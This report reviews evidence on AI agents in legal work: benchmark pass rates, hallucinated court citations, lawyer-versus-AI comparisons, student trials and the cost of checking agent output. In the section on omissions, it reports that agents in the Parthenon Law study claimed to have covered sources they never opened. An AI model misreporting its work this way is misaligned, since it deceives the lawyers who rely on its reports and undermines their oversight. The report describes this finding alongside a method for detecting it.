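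Claude Opus 4.8 did best of the 13 models in the October 2026 paper, passing 42.9% of questions and earning 85.4% of the available points when Vals AI gave partial credit. Across all the models, 27.2% of answers passed. Another 29.5% missed at least one central point, usually the main legal conclusion, and these made up about 41% of failures. A further 4.3% met every criterion and failed only because of a source. That is about one in seven of the answers that met every criterion, but about 6% of all failures. Most failing answers lacked a rule, an authority or a conclusion that the question required.

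The trailer question shows why sources still matter. Claude Opus 4.8 made 38 tool calls and cited eight authorities, all valid, but missed one of the 12 criteria. Kimi K2.6 made 174 calls and met all 12 criteria but cited nothing, and both answers failed. A lawyer could verify Claude's answer by opening eight documents, but would have to find the law from scratch to verify Kimi's.

Models did much worse without tools for accessing legal sources. Claude Opus 4.8 passed only 8.7% of questions without them, and the 13 models lost 22.5 points on average. Opus still earned 63% of the points, so a model working from memory can produce an answer that looks mostly right but is almost never complete. More searching didn't help by itself. Opus took the fewest turns of any model, while Kimi K2.6 took nearly 100 per question and passed 15.5%.

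Agents did worse where authorities conflicted or had to be combined, for example when courts disagreed or several states' laws applied. They passed 20.4% of these questions and 29.9% of the others. Every model did worse on these questions, and longer lists of criteria don't explain the gap, since these questions had slightly fewer criteria. With access to a case-law database, agents passed 28.7% of questions about whether a rule was still in force, which was close to the average. Citators don't weigh authorities against one another, so the reviewer still has to do that.

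The grades are uncertain because experienced lawyers disagree about what counts as a correct answer. Vals AI had three attorneys grade 45 answers on a total of 341 criteria. It reports that the attorneys agreed with their majority on 83.4% of criteria, but a note to the results describes this figure as the average agreement between two attorneys. The three were split on about half the criteria if the first description is right, and on about a quarter if the second is.

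GPT-5.4, which Vals AI chose as judge, matched the attorneys' majority on 87.4% of criteria. It agreed with the majority on whether a whole answer passed 86.7% of the time, compared with 87.9% for the attorneys. Roughly one verdict in eight could therefore change with the grader. The model was slightly stricter than the attorneys, so the published scores may be a little low.

Scores have risen since the paper's tests. On the live leaderboard of 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 55.77%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 Max, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 55.29% each. The percentages fit a set of 208 questions, about half the total, so one question would separate first place from second. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 43.75% on the leaderboard, close to its result in the paper, which suggests that the 12-point gain comes from better models rather than easier questions.

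The leading models still perform unevenly across areas of law. In family law, the best model passes 45.5% of questions. The average model passes 15.9% of family law questions and 48.8% of health law questions. The leaderboard's breakdown by question type again shows a low pass rate on questions involving conflicting authorities, 20.7% compared with 28.4% overall. But the breakdown covers only 14 models, all ranked 25th or lower, so it can't show whether the current leaders have closed the gap.

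### From commercial research tools to current agents

The figure lawyers most often hear about AI research tools comes from a study that Magesh and colleagues first released in 2024 and published in 2025. They fixed their method in advance and tested LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters products that search a legal database before answering. The makers had marketed some of these tools as free of hallucinations, but *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Magesh and colleagues counted both wrong answers and answers whose sources didn't support them. In a separate study, general-purpose models hallucinated at least 58% of the time.

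Those rates can't be compared with the failure rates on Legal Research Bench, where an answer also fails if it leaves something out. In the closest later test of commercial products, Vals AI compared Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT on 200 research questions in October 2025. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing, so the test doesn't show whether the products in the older study have improved.

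Tests suggest that legal research systems make fewer errors when they search for sources before answering, but still make some. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested four models with two search methods on questions about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and Luxembourg's civil code. The best combination, keyword search with GPT-5, produced at least one unsupported or contradicted claim in 8.3% of answers on the civil code and 20.1% on the GDPR. The worst, which used a small open model, did so in 48.3%. Most of the faulty answers contained only one such claim, which makes them hard to spot. All four models were at least a year old when the paper was published.

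Models have also become less likely to invent cases, though not steadily. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting requests to eight generations of the default ChatGPT model and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of false citations fell from around 25% for early models to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and the cases were less famous, so they take longer to check.

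The main change since 2024 is that an agent can now open the cases it cites. This makes invented cases easier to avoid, but the agent can still misread a decision or stop searching before it finds the one that matters.

### Where agents go wrong along the way

A correct final answer can rest on bad reasoning. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore graded the whole record of each run, including the agent's reasoning and tool use. The study ran 18 combinations of model and software on 3,414 questions of Chinese law. A model acting as judge looked for 27 kinds of legal and process errors. Legal errors include invented statutes, missed exceptions and wrong deadlines. Process errors occur when the agent reaches a conclusion too early, forgets earlier information, calls the wrong tool or misreads a tool's output.

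Even the best combination, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro, made at least one error in 89% of runs, with legal errors in 88% and process errors in 62%. Zhou and colleagues sort errors by the kind of step, so their results don't show whether agents go wrong early or late in a run.

On questions with a fixed answer, an average of 68% of the runs that reached the correct answer still contained a legal error, and 37% contained a process error. The process error rate depended strongly on the harness, the software around the model, and ranged from 7% to 85%. The legal error rate stayed between 61% and 78% across all combinations of model and harness. A better harness may therefore stop an agent from losing track of its work without making it much more reliable on the law.

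The errors also tended to occur together. Agents that got a deadline wrong got the route of appeal or remedy wrong 2.8 times as often as chance would predict. As with failed criteria in Harvey's test, one mistake is a reason to recheck the points that depend on it.

The 89% overstates how often agents would err on ordinary questions. Zhou and colleagues kept a fixed-answer question only if six models had failed it in all four of their attempts, and a list of 27 errors gives an agent many chances to fail. Chinese law also relies more on statutes than American law does. The result on right answers with wrong reasons is more useful to a reviewer, because a client may apply a memo's reasoning to its next contract, where the error could change the outcome.

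### Counting false citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps the largest public count of false AI citations. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people without a lawyer, but Hicks reports more than 800 involving licensed lawyers. A separate British tracker has reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

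Charlotin's quarterly count may have peaked. It was 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He credits better models and tools for the decline, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

Late entries may explain part of the decline. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. But the database held only 690 in mid-December 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Charlotin has probably added many older decisions since then, and the counts for recent quarters could grow in the same way.

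None of these numbers is an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written law. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, a post by a legal software company, divides about 955 American cases by the 40 million lawsuits filed since January 2023 and gets one in 41,000. But many of those lawsuits involved no AI. The number that did is also growing fast. Brinsa describes a Stanford estimate that lawyers used AI for about 5% of the complaints they filed in one California county in 2024 and about a third in 2026. If use grows that quickly, the number of false citations can rise even as the rate per AI-assisted filing falls.

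The count also omits errors that nobody caught. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* mainly includes cases where a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. An opponent or judge must notice the error, and the court must discuss it in a decision that Charlotin can find. This favours errors that are easy to prove. *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026) ranks invented citations first among the types of error, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations. Invented citations may rank first more because opponents can look them up than because AI tools make that error most often.

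Most of the work that law firms hand to agents never reaches a court. If the Crestview report misdescribed a Delaware decision on mergers, no opposing lawyer would read the report and no judge would rule on it. The error would be found only if someone on the buyer's side read the decision, or if a dispute arose after the sale.

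## Agents compared with lawyers, and lawyers working with AI

Lawyers and courts also make errors that nobody notices. When a person sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, a ruling without a trial. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) audited 188 such judgments from the Superior Court of Los Angeles, all won by companies that buy old debts. In 4% of the cases, a defect such as a missed filing deadline should have prevented any judgment. In 10% the court should have awarded less, and in 32% it should first have made the creditor correct the papers. The court's attorneys have about four minutes to check each case against more than a dozen requirements.

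Human error rates depend heavily on working conditions. In a random sample of 92 requests for judgment, the court rejected none, although six had a defect that should have prevented judgment. Worledge and colleagues then gave law students a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, and the students rejected 8 of the 11 cases with such a defect. A fair test would compare an agent with a lawyer working under the conditions the client could actually expect.

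Harvey's benchmark has no human score, and *Parthenon Law* (2026) only roughly estimates that each task would take a lawyer 3 to 20 hours. Smaller studies do include people, but they differ in what they compare. A client who wants to replace a lawyer needs to know how the agent's work compares with the lawyer's. A firm buying AI for its staff needs to know whether lawyers do better with AI than without it. A firm deciding whether anyone should rework the agent's drafts needs to compare lawyers using AI with AI alone. Researchers have most carefully tested whether AI helps lawyers, and know much less about what a lawyer adds to AI.

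### AI against professors and practising lawyers

The most carefully blinded comparison with experts comes from law teaching. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, recruited 16 contract law professors from 14 American law schools. The professors proposed questions that first-year students ask in office hours, and the researchers picked 40. Some called for a case or a rule, while others posed a hypothetical dispute or a policy question with no single right answer. Each professor answered some of the questions, as did two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, which could consult the professors' casebook. The researchers gave the systems a target length based on the professors' answers.

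The professors then judged 2,918 anonymous pairs of answers. They chose the one they would rather give a student and flagged any that might mislead them or hinder learning. When one answer came from a colleague and the other from AI, they chose the AI's about 75% of the time. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful, compared with 12% of their colleagues'. Every judge preferred the AI answers overall, and even the most sceptical chose them 56% of the time. Gemini won 77% of comparisons on questions about cases and statutes and 74% on hypotheticals, so its advantage wasn't limited to questions of recall.

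The professors varied far more than the two AI systems did. Judges flagged 1% of one professor's answers and nearly 40% of another's. The professors' win rates against AI ranged from 3% to 51%, so the AI systems were about as good as the best professor and much better than the weakest. A client comparing an agent with a lawyer could likewise reach opposite conclusions depending on the lawyer.

Hiding the authorship was important because, according to *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students rated documents as more correct when a label attributed them to a human. They generally preferred a longer document to a brief one, but rated the brief one higher when it was labelled as written by a person and the longer one as written by AI. Salinas and colleagues also checked whether style explained their result. Longer answers won more often, but the AI answers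 won more often than their length, structure and other measurable features predicted.

The professors explained a largely settled area of law to someone who had asked a clear question, which resembles only a small part of legal practice. They didn't have to search a client's files, find the current law of a particular state or notice an issue that the question didn't mention. An agent reviewing Crestview's contracts has to at least search the files and notice such issues. The professors' flags also measured harm to a student's learning, not the risk of costing a client money. Only 16 of the 60 eligible professors took part, and those from top-ranked schools were overrepresented, so the human answers may have been better than average.

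The study weakens the argument that AI competes with experts only where an answer is plainly right or wrong. When two or more judges saw the same pair of answers, they agreed most often on policy questions, about 77% of the time. The judges seem to have shared a standard, which the AI answers met more often than their colleagues' answers did. Salinas and colleagues later used another language model to rank newer models, after checking that its verdicts usually matched those of the majority of professors. Claude Opus 4.7 came first, and every AI system ranked above the average professor. This ranking is weaker evidence than the professors' own verdicts, because AI judges tend to favour longer answers and answers from related models.

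The closest comparisons between lawyers and AI tools on ordinary legal work date from 2025. LegalBenchmarks.ai, a research group, gave 30 contract-drafting tasks to 13 AI tools and to in-house commercial lawyers with an average of ten years' experience. LawNext reports that the lawyers produced a reliable first draft 56.7% of the time, while the tools ranged from 44% to 73.3%. The best lawyer scored 70%, or 21 reliable drafts out of 30, one fewer than the best tool. The tasks were small, and the lawyers took nearly 13 minutes on each.

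Lawyers and tools made different mistakes. In a clause with a 10% penalty, one lawyer typed 9%, while every tool copied the figure correctly. In tasks with high legal risk, specialised legal tools gave an explicit warning in 83% of drafts and general tools in 55%, but the lawyers gave none. Some of the lawyers may have noticed a risk but not thought a draft was the place to mention it. The lawyers were better than the tools at working out what the client wanted and at avoiding unnecessary concessions. When one task put company details in a screenshot, only a lawyer copied them all correctly.

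Vals AI's October 2025 test of legal research compared four AI products with lawyers, who could use digital search tools. All four beat the average lawyer on accuracy, the authority of their sources, and whether the answer was fit to send to a client, according to Fortune (2025). Scott, writing for the website Legal Cheek, adds that lawyers still did better on questions that needed more nuance.

*When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes a more recent test, in which Thomson Reuters evaluated its own product, CoCounsel, on 50 tasks that would each take a lawyer an estimated six hours. CoCounsel finished each in under eight minutes, and attorneys judged its answer stronger than the expert-written reference answer on nearly 40% of tasks. Thomson Reuters chose the tasks, wrote the reference answers and profits from a good result. But the reference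 answers are also likely to be better than what a busy associate would write, so the test probably sets a higher standard than ordinary practice.

Across these tests, AI does best against lawyers on short, clearly defined questions. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) draws the same distinction from a range of legal benchmarks and concludes that success on individual tasks doesn't yet mean AI can reliably complete demanding work with many steps.

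### Law students with and without AI

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* that the right test is whether lawyers who use AI outperform comparable lawyers who don't, rather than how AI compares with lawyers. He has co-written three randomised trials of this question, all with law students. Because students are randomly assigned to use AI or not on a task, a difference in results is unlikely to arise just because better or keener students chose the tool.

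Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, ran the first trial in the summer of 2023 with GPT-4, the leading model of the time. Fifty-nine Minnesota students each completed four tasks, two of them with GPT-4. One group used it to draft a court complaint and a house-painting contract, and the other used it for a section of an employee handbook and a memo to a client. The students had about two hours of video training and recorded their own time. The researchers graded the work without knowing who had used AI.

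| Task | Grade without GPT-4 (out of 4) | Grade with GPT-4 | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 3.00 | 3.24 | −32% |
| Complaint | 3.14 | 3.31 | −24% |
| Employee handbook | 3.20 | 3.26 | −21% |
| Client memo | 2.92 | 2.85 | −12% |

The time savings were statistically significant on every task, but the improvement in grades was significant only for the contract. On the two tasks where GPT-4 helped, weaker students gained the most and the best students gained little. For the complaint, students who were a full grade point apart on another task would be expected to differ by 0.66 points without GPT-4 and 0.16 points with it.

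The second trial, reported in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), found larger gains in quality. It tested two tools from 2024: o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI, a product that searches a legal database and bases its answers on what it finds. In the trial, 127 students from Minnesota and the University of Michigan completed six assignments, some without AI and some with one of the two tools (LawNext, 2025). On four of the six, o1-preview improved quality by about 10% to 28% and Vincent AI by 8% to 15%.

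Neither tool improved the one transactional assignment, a non-disclosure agreement, whereas GPT-4 had helped most with a contract in the earlier trial. The effect may depend on the agreement, the tool and the instructions, so a firm can't assume AI will help with contracts in general.

The students were also faster on five of the six assignments, by 14% to 37% with Vincent AI and 12% to 28% with o1-preview. The preprint of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reported productivity gains of 38% to 115% for Vincent AI and 34% to 140% for o1-preview. The published version reports statistically significant gains of 50% to 130%. The larger gains probably reflect better quality as well as speed, since a worker who takes 28% less time produces only about 39% more per hour.

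AI improved the students' work mainly in clarity, organisation and professional tone. Evidence that it improved accuracy was mixed, except that o1-preview helped when students had to analyse a single document supplied by the researchers. Assignments done with o1-preview contained 11 hallucinations in total, while those done with Vincent AI contained three, about the same as those done without AI. This is a problem for supervisors because a clear, well-organised memo looks more trustworthy even when it is no more accurate.

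Two law firms and the two universities' law schools paid for the study. OpenAI and vLex, the company that owns Vincent AI, gave the students free access to their tools but no money.

### Whether using AI weakens legal reasoning

The third trial tested the common fear that lawyers who let AI read the law for them won't understand it themselves. Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Schwarcz ran it with about 100 second- and third-year Minnesota students and published it in April 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*. Before analysing the results, they registered a prediction that early AI use would hurt later work.

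Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the paper, describes the study's four stages. First, students had up to 75 minutes to read five sources on an unfamiliar area of property law and write a memo combining them into a single rule. Half used Gemini 2.5 Pro and half had no AI. Next, all students answered six multiple-choice questions without AI or the sources. They then had up to 60 minutes to write a second memo applying the rule to a client's problem, also without AI. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

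The students who used AI at the start wrote better first memos, by 50% to 70% according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, and finished sooner. Contrary to the prediction, early AI use didn't reduce their understanding of the law, and they also wrote better second memos, when nobody had AI. In an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz explained that the advantage in the second memos disappeared once the researchers took account of the quality of the first. Schwarcz concludes that AI had helped students understand the rule, and that this understanding carried over.

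Better notes could also explain this pattern, even if the students understood the law no better. They could consult their first memo while writing the second, and the AI group had better notes to work from. On the multiple-choice questions, which students answered without notes, the study found that AI did no harm. Either explanation is good news for a firm in the short term, but the difference matters for an associate who must answer a judge's question without notes.

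In the revision stage, students with weak drafts improved them with AI, while students with strong drafts often made them worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with 20 minutes left accepted small wording changes that made their analysis less precise, but acknowledges that this is speculation. Chance could also explain part of the pattern. A memo may get a high grade partly because the grader was generous, and it would then tend to score lower on a second grading even if nobody had changed it. Low-scoring memos would likewise tend to rise. Since every student revised with AI, the trial can't show what 20 minutes of unaided revision would have done. Schwarcz's advice is still sensible. According to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, Schwarcz recommends using AI on narrow parts of a project, only where the lawyer can assess its reasoning, and sparingly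 when tired or short of time.

The experiment lasted three hours, so it can't show what happens to lawyers who rely on AI for years. Schwarcz still considers long-term loss of skill the biggest risk and knows of no data on it. Bednar and colleagues fear that new lawyers in particular may never learn to keep working on a hard question and trace an argument back to its premises. A separate problem is whether firms will still have enough junior work to train them.

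### How far the trials apply to practising lawyers

AI would probably improve the quality of experienced lawyers' work less than it did for these students. In the first trial, GPT-4 helped weaker students most, and in the third, only students with weaker drafts clearly benefited from AI revision. Experienced lawyers might be better at spotting what an AI draft has left out, but none of the three trials tested that.

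Choi and colleagues expect practising lawyers to save more time than the students they tested, because lawyers have specialised tools, more practice with them and newer models. This is plausible, but a larger gain in quality is less certain, since the trials give little sign that AI improves work that is already strong.

The students wrote the final documents themselves, so the trials are better evidence about assisted work than about delegated work. The assignments were also much smaller than a due diligence review. The longest, the client memo in the first trial, took about four hours without AI and relied on four cases the researchers supplied.

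All the models in the trials are out of date. Midwest Frontier AI is partly right that studies of how people respond to AI stay useful for longer than studies of what a particular model can do, but people's behaviour also changes as models improve. Choi and colleagues cite a study of recruiters by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who argues that people have less reason to stay attentive when the AI gets better. Newer models may therefore produce better drafts but also make lawyers read them less carefully.

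### What a lawyer adds to AI

Artificial Lawyer's *AI Tools Sometimes Better Than Human Lawyers* (2025) reports that, in the contract-drafting study, lawyers alone produced reliable drafts in 56.7% of tasks, AI alone in 57%, and lawyers using AI in 61.5%. The combination should do best if lawyers and AI make different mistakes, and the study's examples suggest that they do. But its lead over AI alone was only 4.5 percentage points, which is between one and two drafts on 30 tasks. The best AI tool working alone scored 73.3%, well above the average for lawyers using AI, so choosing a better tool could matter more than adding a lawyer to an average one.

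Worledge and colleagues ran a more rigorous test. They used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, to build an assistant that checks a debt case against seven requirements and cites the passage in the file that supports each answer. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it, and compared both groups' answers with the assistant's own.

| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
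|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and filing deadline | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance owed | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof of agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Request matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Average | 88% | 93% | 94% |

Students using the assistant were about five percentage points more accurate than unaided students, and 26% faster. They were about one point more accurate than the assistant alone, a difference that wasn't statistically significant, and did slightly worse than it in checking whether the creditor's request matched the complaint. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students had avoided.

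AI assistance reduced errors most where students had to search many pages for one fact. Worledge and colleagues suggest using such tools where a person can verify an answer faster than they could find it. In change-of-control review, a lawyer can do this for the clauses an agent quotes, but would still have to search the contracts for any it missed.

A small gain from review is what simple arithmetic predicts once AI is fairly accurate. Suppose the AI gets a share *e* of points wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors, but also changes a share *s* of the correct points into errors. The final error rate is

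*e*(1 − *c*) + *s*(1 − *e*).

A reviewer improves the work only if they correct more of the AI's wrong answers than they overturn correct ones. In the debt study, the assistant was wrong on an average of 7.3% of points, and the students using it were wrong on 6.3%. If the students corrected half of its errors, they must have overturned about 3% of its correct answers. With an AI that was wrong on only 1% of points, reviewers who corrected and overturned answers at the same rates would raise the error rate to more than 3%. In practice, they would probably overturn fewer answers as they came to trust the tool, but would probably catch fewer errors too.

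The best agent in Vals AI's November test left an average of 2.2 failures per document. A lawyer who fixed half of them would reduce the total only if they introduced fewer than about one new error per document. Even if the total didn't fall, the lawyer's review could still be worthwhile if the corrected errors were more serious than the new ones.

None of these studies tests lawyers working with an agent from late 2026, so the evidence about what lawyers add today is indirect. Agents still leave at least one failure in about three-quarters of their documents on Harvey's test, and CoCounsel's answers beat the experts' on fewer than half the tasks even in its maker's own evaluation. Both results suggest a skilled lawyer could still improve much of what agents produce, but they don't show that a typical reviewer would find the right things to change.

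The contract-drafting study suggests that a lawyer's most useful contribution may be information the agent never received. The lawyers in the study did better at judging what the client wanted and which concessions to refuse. In the Crestview deal, a lawyer might know from a phone call that the buyer would accept losing the exclusive Pinnacle licence for a lower price. An agent could not learn this from the 19 files, but if the lawyer included it in the instructions, the agent could use it in the first draft. Much of the lawyer's contribution would then come before the agent started work.

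## What checking costs and when it pays

A lawyer who briefs an agent well still has to check what it hands back, and the check can use up the time the agent saved. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that it often will. His argument has four steps:

1. Generative AI reproduces patterns in text with no link to the facts behind them, and its users can't see how it reaches an answer.
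2. Lawyers owe strict duties of honesty to courts and clients, so they must verify whatever it produces.
3. The net value of AI is what it saves minus what verification costs.
4. More important work needs more verification, so any gain in efficiency brings a matching rise in the cost of checking.

He concludes that AI's net value for lawyers will often be negligible, even in research, drafting and document review. In a shorter commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he calls this a hypothesis.

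Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* gives the example of a research job that would take a lawyer ten hours. The AI returns an answer with 25 citations, and the lawyer must confirm that each case exists and supports the point. That could take eight hours or more, or at least about 19 minutes per case.

### How far the paradox holds

The subtraction is sound only if it compares the whole job done with AI to the whole job done by hand. *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a critique on the Canadian legal website Slaw, objects that lawyers already verify everything, including junior colleagues' memos and expert reports. A partner would review an associate's Crestview report too, so AI adds only the extra checking that an agent's report needs. In the research example, a lawyer working by hand would also have read the 25 cases as part of the ten hours, and an eight-hour check would still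 save two hours.

Yuvaraj also overlooks human error and relies on dated studies, according to the critique. The hallucination rate he cites for legal research tools comes from Magesh and colleagues' study of 2024 products. An agent that opens a contract and quotes the clause is less opaque than the tools he describes, because its reader can check the quote. A reader replying on Slaw defended the paradox, arguing that a lawyer can spend a long time hunting for a case that doesn't exist and must also worry about what the AI left out. Lookup tools have made the hunt much shorter, but they don't help with omissions.

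Neither side timed lawyers checking an agent's work, though Slaw faults Yuvaraj for having no time-and-motion data. Williams (2026) writes in *From Process to Evidence* that existing studies don't measure how easily lawyers can spot legal AI's errors. The trials with law students found time savings, but the recorded times included only the checking the students chose to do, which may have been too little.

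*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) estimates the time saved in other professions, using figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. An expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. An expert who reviews every draft can therefore work at most 3.7 times faster, even if the drafts are instant and perfect. Graders preferred the drafts of GPT-5, a 2025 model, to the expert's own work 39% of the time. If the expert redid all the others from scratch, the average task would take 360 minutes including the review, 11% less than without the model.

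That is close to Yuvaraj's "negligible". But if nine drafts in ten were good enough to use, the same calculation would give 154 minutes, a saving of 62%. An agent's value therefore depends much more on how many drafts pass review than on how fast it writes. This example uses the graders' review time, and a lawyer who had to rely on the draft might need longer.

The weakest step is the claim that checking costs rise to match the gains. Lijo models checking as a search in which each minute is equally likely to turn up an error that remains. Suppose finding an error takes five minutes on average, one draft in ten has an error, and a missed error takes ten hours to fix. The lawyer should then check for about 12 minutes. If a missed error would take a hundred hours to fix, the right checking time only doubles, to about 24 minutes.

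The result changes if errors are hard to find. If finding one takes an hour on average, the lawyer in the ten-hour case shouldn't check at all, because the search takes more time than it is worth. In the hundred-hour case, the lawyer should search for well over two hours. Yuvaraj's paradox is therefore most convincing for important work whose errors are slow to find, such as a research memo that may have missed a controlling case, and much less convincing for a report that quotes its sources.

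### A rule for when to check

A check pays when

chance of a material error × chance the checker catches it × loss if nobody does > cost of the check.

Dividing the cost by the other two quantities gives a break-even point, the error rate below which the check costs more than it saves.

Two jobs show how the rule works. In the first, an agent drafts a routine confidentiality agreement, and a lawyer charging $600 an hour takes 15 minutes to check it and catches 70% of material errors. Most such agreements never lead to a dispute. If one faulty agreement in a hundred causes a $500,000 loss, the average loss per faulty agreement is $5,000. In the second job, lawyers charging $700 an hour spend 40 hours checking the Crestview report and catch 60% of material errors. Each error they miss costs the buyer $2 million, less than half a percent of the purchase price.

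The remaining number is the chance of an error, which differs greatly between agents. On Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting averages 0.75 material hallucinations per task, while GPT-6.2 Astra at its high setting averages 0.03. Claude Fable 5.2 also costs about ten times as much to run, at $39.84 per task against $3.86.

The table is based on errors falling at random, in which case an average of 0.75 errors per document means that 53% of documents contain at least one. The share would be 75% if no document had more than one error, and 25% if every faulty document had three. At 0.03 errors per task, about 3% of tasks contain an error if errors fall at random, and at most 3% do in any case.

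| | Confidentiality agreement | Merger report |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the check | $150 | $28,000 |
| Break-even chance of an error | 4.3% | 2.3% |
| Expected loss avoided, 0.75 errors per task | about $1,850 | about $630,000 |
| Expected loss avoided, 0.03 errors per task | about $100 | about $35,000 |

With the less accurate agent, both checks save more than they cost. Even if only a quarter of documents were faulty, checking the confidentiality agreement would cost $150 and avoid $875 of losses. With the more accurate agent, checking that agreement costs more than it saves, and checking the merger report saves only slightly more than it costs. Agents would probably make fewer errors in a short standard agreement than in the benchmark's long tasks, so checking every routine agreement may save less than the table shows.

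The chance of catching an error is the least certain assumption. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors in a scientific paper, or 29%. If lawyers did no better on the Crestview report, a 40-hour check of the more accurate agent's work would cost $28,000 and avoid about $17,000 of losses. A shorter check of the few most important contracts would be a better use of the money.

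For the merger report, though, 3% greatly understates the risk because it covers only statements that conflict with the client's file. The same agent met 92.5% of the benchmark's criteria, so on average it missed four or five of the roughly 60 in each task. Not all of those misses would cost the client money, but any of them could be a missing termination right. If even one report in ten had such a gap, a check that caught 60% of the gaps would avoid $120,000 of losses.

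Before a firm stops checking a kind of document, it needs evidence that the agent's error rate is below the break-even point. Lijo's rule of thumb is to divide three by the break-even rate, which gives the number of consecutive error-free drafts needed to be 95% confident of this. For the confidentiality agreement, that is about 70 drafts, which a busy firm could collect in weeks. For the merger report it is nearly 130, and few firms would see that many reports of the same kind from the same agent before the agent changed. The rule covers only the economics, and professional rules may require a check even when it costs more than it saves.

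### Why omissions are harder to find

A reviewer can check a false statement against its source, but an omission leaves nothing on the page to check. Williams concludes that reviewing the output can't be enough "even in principle", and that someone has to redo the work. One New York judge has called the omission of controlling decisions from the state's own appeal courts a major problem with AI-generated filings. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that a summary can reverse its source's meaning by leaving things out, even if every statement in it is accurate. It also cites a study of AI summaries in medical records, in which omissions (3.45%) were more than twice as common as hallucinations (1.47%).

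The clearest test comes from science. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) altered ten published psychology papers to contain 100 errors, some made by changing text and others by deleting it, then ran the papers through language models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors. Seven errors were missed by every system, and all seven were deletions. One was the removal of a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures.

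Lawyers can make some omissions visible by changing what they ask for. If the instruction for Crestview requires a table with a row for each of the 19 files, an agent that finds no change-of-control clause in a supply contract has to record that, and a lawyer can open the contract and check. *Parthenon Law* found agents claiming to have covered sources they never opened, and a reviewer can catch this by comparing the report with the harness's log of opened files. Neither method works well for legal research, because nobody has a complete list of the authorities that might apply.

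### How courts came to accept machine review

Litigation lawyers solved a version of the omission problem more than a decade ago. In a large American lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of emails and files for those relevant to the case. With technology-assisted review, lawyers label a sample of documents for relevance, and software learns from the labels and sorts the rest. The team then sets aside the documents the software classes as irrelevant. A federal court in New York accepted the method in 2012 in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, and courts still accept it because the parties can measure its reliability.

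The main measure is recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search found. Reviewers can easily measure precision, the share of selected documents that are relevant, because they read what the software selected. Recall also depends on the documents the software rejected, which nobody has read, so the team estimates it by checking a sample of them.

Suppose a company has collected a million documents. The software selects 100,000, and reviewers confirm that 36,000 of those are relevant, so precision is 36%. The team then draws a random sample from the 900,000 discarded documents and finds that 1% are relevant. That implies about 9,000 missed documents. The collection therefore holds about 45,000 relevant documents, and recall is

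36,000 ÷ (36,000 + 9,000) = 80%.

The estimate's margin of error depends on the sample size. If the team read 1,500 discarded documents and found 15 relevant ones, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 88%. With 6,000 documents and 60 relevant ones, the range narrows to 76% to 84%. Reading the smaller sample might take a few days, while reading all the discards would take years. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's 1985 study, who greatly overestimated their recall, had never looked at such a sample.

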